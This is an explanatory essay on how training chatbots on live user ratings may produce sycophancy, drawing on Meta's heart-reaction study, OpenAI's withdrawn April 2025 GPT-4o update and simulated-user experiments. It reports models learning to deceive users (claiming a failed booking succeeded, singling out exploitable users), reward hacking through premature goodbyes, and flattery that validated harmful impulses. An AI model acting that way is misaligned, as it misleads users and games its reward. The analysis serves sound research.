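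A thumbs-up button always collects ratings from the person who wrote the prompt, so if the conjecture is right, these ratings are among the riskiest to train on. Existing preference datasets don't allow a clean comparison. Chatbot Arena voters favoured agreement with invalid moral claims much more than HH-RLHF workers did, but both groups may have been rating replies to their own words. Bhattacharjee and colleagues describe the HH-RLHF workers as playing the part of a user, though other researchers point out that Anthropic's annotators talked to the models themselves.

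### Simulated users, then real ones

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) repeatedly trained small open models on thumbs-up and thumbs-down reactions from simulated users, played by other language models. The simulated users asked for personal advice, political opinions or help with a booking, and often rewarded answers that were pleasant but harmful or untrue. The models soon learned to give such answers, such as claiming that a failed booking had succeeded.

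In the advice setting, this happened even when only 2% of the simulated users rewarded bad answers. The model used clues to identify those users and treated everyone else properly. The theorems help explain why the sensible reactions of the other 98% don't cancel the bias. Each prompt has its own reward gap, and the prompt includes whatever the user has revealed. Williams and colleagues add that paid annotators are harder to exploit than users because a model usually knows nothing about the annotator who will rate its answer.

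Standard tests of sycophancy often failed to detect the problem. Mixing in safety training helped little, and using another model to filter out harmful examples worked only in some settings. In the booking task, the filter stopped the model from lying about the booking, but the model learned to talk users out of booking at all.

These results showed what could happen if some users reacted as the simulated ones did, but not how many real users would. Later work has trained models on real people's ratings. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) used ratings from an earlier project in which 1,500 people in 75 countries wrote their own prompts and scored the answers. They trained a small Llama model on these ratings in two ways, one of them adapted to each person. They then invited 530 of the raters back to compare the trained models with untrained versions, without telling them which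 was which.

Another language model scored the trained models half a point higher for sycophancy on a scale from 1 to 10. People also preferred the trained models, by 4.3 and 5.8 points out of 100. With length and other traits held constant, each extra point of sycophancy went with a 2.25-point higher rating, so the half-point increase would account for only about 1.1 points of the preference. Most of the preference came from other traits, such as longer and more specific answers.

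This is what one would expect if people reward agreement with their own views and training makes models agree more. It doesn't confirm the conjecture, because Kirk and colleagues didn't train a model on independent raters' judgements of the same answers. Their sycophancy scores also cover flattery and avoidance of disagreement in general, not just agreement with false beliefs.

The same project tested how well simulated users match real ones. Shown a participant's four conversations, GPT-4o picked that person's favourite model 40% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. The participants' own scores matched their rankings 69% of the time. But the simulated users' choices favoured sycophancy about as much as real people's did. Simulations like those of 2024 may therefore predict reasonably well which way ratings push a model, but poorly which users will push it that way. OpenAI and Meta have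 since trained models on the reactions of people using their products.

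## What happened when live user reactions entered training

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta trained a model on heart reactions from people using its Meta AI chatbot. OpenAI has explained in less detail how it used thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks to train the GPT-4o update that it withdrew in April 2025. Neither account includes a test of whether training on this feedback made a model agree more with users who were wrong.

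### Meta's heart reactions

Users of Meta AI can hold a finger on a reply and choose a heart, which they do for about 0.1% of the chatbot's messages. Han and colleagues chose hearts over thumbs partly because hearts better predicted who would keep using the chatbot. When the share of hearts on a person's first day was 10 percentage points higher, the odds that the person was still active in the second week were 8% higher, compared with 5% for thumbs-up. People who already like a chatbot may both give hearts and come back, so this doesn't show that earning more hearts would keep more users.

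The researchers trained a reward model to predict the chance that a reply would receive a heart, based on the reply and the conversation before it. They used a million replies, a tenth of which had received a heart. Given one reply with a heart and one without, the model scored the one with the heart higher about 85% of the time. Some of that success may come from the conversation rather than the reply, since a user who has just typed "thank you so much" is likely to click the heart whatever the chatbot writes next.

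They then trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, identical except for the weight on predicted hearts, which was 0, 0.1 or 0.3. Every version also had a helpfulness reward weighted 0.7 and a safety reward weighted 0.3. They compared the versions in an A/B test, which assigns users at random to different versions and compares how those users behave. Each version answered at least a million prompts.

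| | Weight 0 | Weight 0.1 | Weight 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hearts per million messages | 1,000 | 1,097 | 1,280 |
| Change in hearts | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Unsafe answers in safety tests | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Messages containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The 28% gain means that the share of messages earning a heart rose from 0.100% to 0.128%, or 28 more hearts per 100,000 messages. If satisfaction follows a bell curve and only the most satisfying 0.1% of messages earn a heart, that rise requires an average improvement of only about 0.07 standard deviations, much less than the 0.33 for approval in the *Science* live chat. Hearts can therefore increase by 28% even when the typical user's experience has barely changed.

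The published 95% intervals are 0.7% to 18.7% for the smaller gain and 18.7% to 37.4% for the larger. They are probably too narrow, because the calculation treats every prompt as independent, although one user may have clicked many of the hearts. The smaller gain might not remain significant with wider intervals, but the larger would unless the true margin of error were about three times the published one.

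The helpfulness score comes from a reward model trained on paid annotators' pairwise preferences, so the formula from the previous section can convert it into a preference rate. With a lead of 0.25 points, the version trained without hearts would probably be annotators' choice over the one trained most heavily on them in roughly 56% of comparisons, even though users gave the second version more hearts.

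### What the hearts rewarded

The most visible change was a more cheerful tone, with more exclamation marks. When a user expressed gratitude, for example, the earlier model wished them a wonderful rest of the day, while a heart-trained version wished them "a blessed day filled with joy, love, and positivity". Average reply length changed by no more than 2%, so users weren't simply rewarding longer replies.

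Training on hearts also made the model say goodbye too early. People often click a heart at the end of a pleasant chat, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to receive one. Both heart-trained versions asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. The version that gave hearts the most weight sometimes said goodbye turn after turn, usually when the user's message was unclear. Han and colleagues call this reward hacking, meaning the model earns reward through a surface feature without improving.

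But the goodbyes can explain little of the gain in hearts. The share of messages containing "bye" rose by about 2 percentage points. If each of those messages was still twice as likely as usual to get a heart, they contributed only about 2 points to the 28-point gain. The rest must have come from something else, such as the warmer tone.

The gains were largest in role-play, relationship support, and casual chat and companionship. These resemble the personal conversations in which participants in the *Science* study favored approving answers.

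Accuracy had little influence on the scores. The replies to which users gave hearts included factual answers they believed to be correct, but the trained reward model was poor at telling factual answers from non-factual ones. Han and colleagues concluded that it was probably useful only for tone and style, and relied on the other rewards for the rest. In the earlier sum, this means that *b*, the value of accuracy, is close to zero. Being right would then add almost nothing to a correction's score, and any positive value of agreement, *a*, would put a wrong but agreeable answer ahead.

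The researchers didn't measure agreement with false claims, so whether *a* was positive is unknown. A model can say goodbye cheerfully and still correct people, so a cheerful goodbye isn't sycophancy. The experiment is good evidence that training on live signals changes a model in ways its developers didn't ask for, but it doesn't directly show that the model became more sycophantic.

### OpenAI's update of April 2025

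OpenAI began releasing a new version of GPT-4o to ChatGPT users on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. By Sunday the company could see something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time.

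According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2 May 2025), the model flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger, urged them to act impulsively and reinforced their negative emotions.

OpenAI first explained, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". In a second explanation, which it described as an early assessment, it said it believed that several changes in the update had together weakened its primary reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. The changes included better use of user feedback, better memory, fresher data and an additional reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI wrote that user feedback "can sometimes favor more agreeable responses, likely amplifying the shift we saw".

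That explanation contains two separate mechanisms. Clicks may favour agreement, and adding any new reward leaves less weight for the old one. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the primary reward puts corrections 0.3 points ahead of agreeing answers, while the thumbs reward puts agreeing answers 1 point ahead. If thumbs make up 10% of the total, corrections still lead by 0.9 × 0.3 − 0.1 × 1 = 0.17 points. If thumbs make up 30%, agreement leads by 0.3 × 1 − 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.09 points. Agreement takes the lead once the thumbs share passes about 23%, and strong optimisation could then turn even a small lead into a habit.

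OpenAI published no test that isolated the effect of the reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It may have had the models to run one, because it normally tests training adjustments separately before combining them. It reported that each change had looked beneficial on its own, but it had no pre-release test for sycophancy, so that assessment could not have covered sycophancy.

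The two posts also leave it unclear how new the signal was. In the first, OpenAI describes thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback as a general part of how it teaches its models. In the second, it says the April update introduced a reward based on that feedback. If the feedback had already influenced earlier versions in some other way, the important change in April was how much it counted.

### How clicks also shaped the decision to release

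Before the release, OpenAI ran its usual checks. The automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off. The company released it anyway because users had responded well, and later called this the wrong decision.

The A/B test was a weak safeguard because it counted thumbs-up, which the model had been trained to earn. Such a model should do well on that test whether its answers have improved or it has only learned to please users.

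Reporting by the New York Times describes a second way in which live behaviour may have selected for agreement. Engineers made many versions of the model and kept the handful that scored best for intelligence and safety. The company then tested several candidates on users, who came back more often to one that staff called "HH", according to The Decoder's summary. *Turning a big dial and constantly looking back at the audience*, by the blogger varunprajan, quotes the Times passage, which attributes this to four employees. Choosing the most popular candidate is a form of best-of-N selection applied to whole models.

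The two accounts differ on what the testers noticed. OpenAI wrote that its hands-on testing hadn't explicitly flagged sycophancy, and that some testers were more concerned about changes in tone and style. The New York Times reported that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone judged HH too sycophantic and warned against releasing it. If the newspaper's sources are right, OpenAI was warned about the sycophancy but gave more weight to its measurements.

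The Decoder also notes that the restored March version had its own problems with sycophancy, so the reward added in April can't be the only reason GPT-4o flattered people.

### What OpenAI changed afterwards

To make GPT-5 less sycophantic, OpenAI scored answers to realistic conversations for sycophancy and used the scores as a reward signal in training, according to its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025). On OpenAI's own sycophancy test, where lower is better, the main GPT-5 model, released in August 2025, scored 0.052, compared with 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o. In early A/B tests, sycophantic answers were 69% less common among free users and 75% less common among paying users.

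These are large reductions, but the test and the training reward both reflect OpenAI's idea of sycophancy. As with a penalty for agreement, a model could learn to agree in ways the scoring misses. The live measurements are more convincing because they come from real conversations, though they also depend on a grader. GPT-5 also differed from GPT-4o in many other ways, so the new reward may not explain all of the reduction.

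OpenAI continued to use live user behaviour in training. GPT-5 included a router, a component that decides which model answers each message. OpenAI trained it continuously on signals such as when users switched models, which answers they preferred, and measured correctness. A router can't make an answer more flattering, but it could learn to send people to whichever model they find more agreeable.

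By 2026 OpenAI was also using complaints to test accuracy. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test built from conversations in which users had flagged a factual error. The test measures whether the new model makes any error and whether it repeats the reported one. Astra did better on both than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. This is a sensible use of live feedback, since someone who reports an error is asking for accuracy. But users can report only the errors they notice, and they are least likely to notice one that confirms what they already believe.

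### The users who wanted GPT-4o back

When GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o in August 2025, many users protested. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) records that they described GPT-4o's successors as "cold" and "robotic". Some had used GPT-4o as a companion or a substitute for a therapist. OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying users within days.

The protest followed a sharp reduction in the model's sycophancy, but people had several reasons to object, so it may not be strong evidence that they reward flattery. In *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, Lai (2026) collected 1,482 English-language posts with the hashtag #keep4o over nine days. About 27% expressed attachment to the model, for instance as a friend. About 13% described relying on it for work, including a creative professional who called its sudden loss a huge blow to business. Others objected mainly to losing the choice,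 and Lai concludes that this turned private complaints into a collective protest. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026), a later study of the movement, also found discussion of notice periods, replacement options and users' rights.

None of these categories separates warmth from agreement. Someone who misses a model that "felt human" may miss its tone, its praise, its familiarity or the way it always agreed with them. The sample is also small and vocal. All the posts came from 381 accounts, which wrote nearly four each on average.

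In January, OpenAI (2026) announced that GPT-4o would leave ChatGPT on 13 February. It explained that it had brought the model back for paying customers because some needed more time to move their work and preferred GPT-4o's "conversational style and warmth". Only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day, which Fortune (2026) put at about 100,000 people. The proportion was probably higher among those who could choose it. Even so, most people had moved to GPT-5.2, which suggests that few valued GPT-4o's manner enough to seek it out. Many may have used whichever model came up first.

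OpenAI says feedback from the protest still shaped the personality of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and the company gave users controls for warmth and enthusiasm. It also had a commercial reason to make its models warmer. The Decoder reports that in October 2025 the head of ChatGPT warned staff that competition was severe and that GPT-5 wasn't connecting with users emotionally, and said the company wanted 5% more daily users by the end of the year.

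### Whether the clicks were to blame

Some commentators treat the cause of GPT-4o's sycophancy as settled. The essay *OpenAI’s myopia just keeps causing alignment problems* traces it directly to training on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. A news summary, *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, reports that OpenAI attributed the problem to overtraining on such clicks, although OpenAI qualified its explanation with "likely".

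There are good reasons to distrust user clicks as a training signal. People usually rate answers to their own prompts, and Shapira and colleagues conjecture that such raters are the most biased towards agreement. In the 2024 experiments by Williams and colleagues, models trained on simulated thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings learned to tell users pleasant falsehoods. The reward Meta derived from users' heart reactions favoured cheerful answers and gave little weight to accuracy.

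The rival interpretation is that live signals are useful if other rewards balance them, and that OpenAI's real failure was in measurement. The AI newsletter Interconnects argues that the company had no measurement that would have shown how strange the model was. OpenAI still considers thumbs data useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. Paid annotators can't easily supply that information, because they don't know whether the user's code ran or the recipe worked.

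Meta's results partly support this reading. At a weight of 0.1, heart reactions rose, the helpfulness score fell only slightly, and the researchers saw none of the repeated goodbyes. But the share of messages containing "bye" still almost tripled, so the lower weight made the side effect smaller and harder to see without removing it.

Balancing rewards also works only against faults that another reward can detect. Meta's heart reward tended to penalise proper refusals, since users rarely give a refusal a heart, and a separate safety reward was meant to counteract this. Meta's experiment had no comparable reward to counteract agreement with false beliefs. OpenAI's primary reward happened to restrain sycophancy, but the company says it didn't notice when that restraint weakened. The two readings are therefore compatible. The clicks probably pushed GPT-4o towards agreement, and OpenAI had no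 test that could have detected this. How much the clicks contributed is unknown, because memory and the other changes arrived in the same update.

### Sycophancy without any clicks

Later experiments have produced sycophancy in models trained without live user reactions, which makes it harder to assume that such reactions caused it in GPT-4o.

Inappropriate agreement may come from the instructions given to AI judges, which often replace human raters in training. In the experiment by Bhattacharjee and colleagues described earlier, criteria that emphasised values such as supportiveness led to 2.95 percentage points more inappropriate agreement than the opposite criteria did.

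Anthropic's model Claude Opus had written the criteria, and those for "social harmony" rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". The difference was largest for supportiveness, at almost 6 points. The researchers had deliberately picked values likely to cause problems, but a company that replaced its users' clicks with an AI judge could reintroduce the same bias through a well-meant instruction.

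Memory is another possible source of inappropriate agreement, and it matters for the April update. Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave 14 models messages from invented users who made doubtful claims, with and without a one-paragraph profile of the user. Placing the user's own profile just before the message raised the rate of inappropriate agreement by 6.97 points on average. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of somebody else made little difference, so the models were apparently adapting to the particular person. The profile added only 3.87 points when a long conversation about mathematics and science separated it from the message.

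No training took place between those comparisons, so a model that behaves well in tests without a profile may become more agreeable once the product remembers its users. The OpenAI update that added the thumbs reward also included changes meant to improve ChatGPT's memory. OpenAI has seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases but has found no evidence that this happens broadly. The memories a product stores are also patchier than a profile written for an experiment, so the effect in ordinary use could be smaller.

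A friendly manner can have a similar effect. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (*Nature*, April 2026), Lujain Ibrahim, Franziska Sofia Hafner and Luc Rocher had GPT-4o rewrite 3,667 chatbot replies from real conversations so that they sounded warmer but kept their content. They then trained five models to imitate the rewritten replies, without using any ratings.

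The warm models gave wrong answers 7.43 percentage points more often than the originals on questions about facts, medicine and conspiracy theories. The difference grew to 11 points when the user also stated a false belief, and to 12.1 points when the user stated a false belief and expressed emotion.

To check whether any retraining would have had this effect, the researchers trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, concise style. Those models' error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the originals' to 13 points lower. The warm models did about as well as the originals on most general tests of knowledge and mathematics, so they hadn't simply lost ability. However, the researchers' description of warmth included validating language as well as empathy and informality, so some of the extra agreement may have come from teaching the models to validate people.

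Training on heart reactions made Meta's chatbot warmer. That warmth could have made it more willing to accept false beliefs, even if no user clicked a heart because the chatbot had agreed. Meta kept a helpfulness reward during training, which may have prevented this. The friendlier styles that OpenAI introduced after the protests over GPT-4o could have had the same effect.

The figures of 2.95, 6.97 and 11 points can't be used to rank these causes by importance, because they come from different models and different questions, and the first compares two opposite sets of criteria rather than a product with and without a feature. They do show that sycophancy in a model trained on clicks can't simply be attributed to the clicks.

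### Training the same model with and without the signal

Researchers could settle the dispute by training copies of one model in the same way, with and without the live signal, and comparing how often each endorses users' false beliefs. Meta has already trained three such versions, which differed only in the weight on hearts. If the company kept them, it could test them on the 3,298 messages that Bhattacharjee and colleagues later wrote, all of which contain doubtful claims. That many messages could reliably reveal a difference of about 3 percentage points.

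A new experiment should include a third copy. Adding a thumbs reward brings in users' preferences but also leaves less weight for everything else, and a simple comparison would mix the two effects. The third copy would receive an extra reward of the same weight, based on independent raters' judgements of the same answers. The possible results would then have different meanings:

- If only the copy trained on thumbs endorses more false beliefs, the users' own reactions are responsible, as Shapira and colleagues' conjecture implies.
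- If both copies with an extra reward do so to the same extent, the likelier explanations are a weakened primary reward or a bias that users and independent raters share.
- If neither does, the signal is safe at that weight, and the cause of GPT-4o's behaviour probably lies elsewhere.

The test messages should include true beliefs as well, because otherwise a model that had learned to contradict everybody would look honest. Running the test with and without a user profile would show whether memory adds to the effect of the signal. Developers should repeat each training run several times, since two runs with identical settings can produce slightly different models. Each of Meta's runs took one or two days on 256 processors, which is a modest amount of computing for a large AI company.
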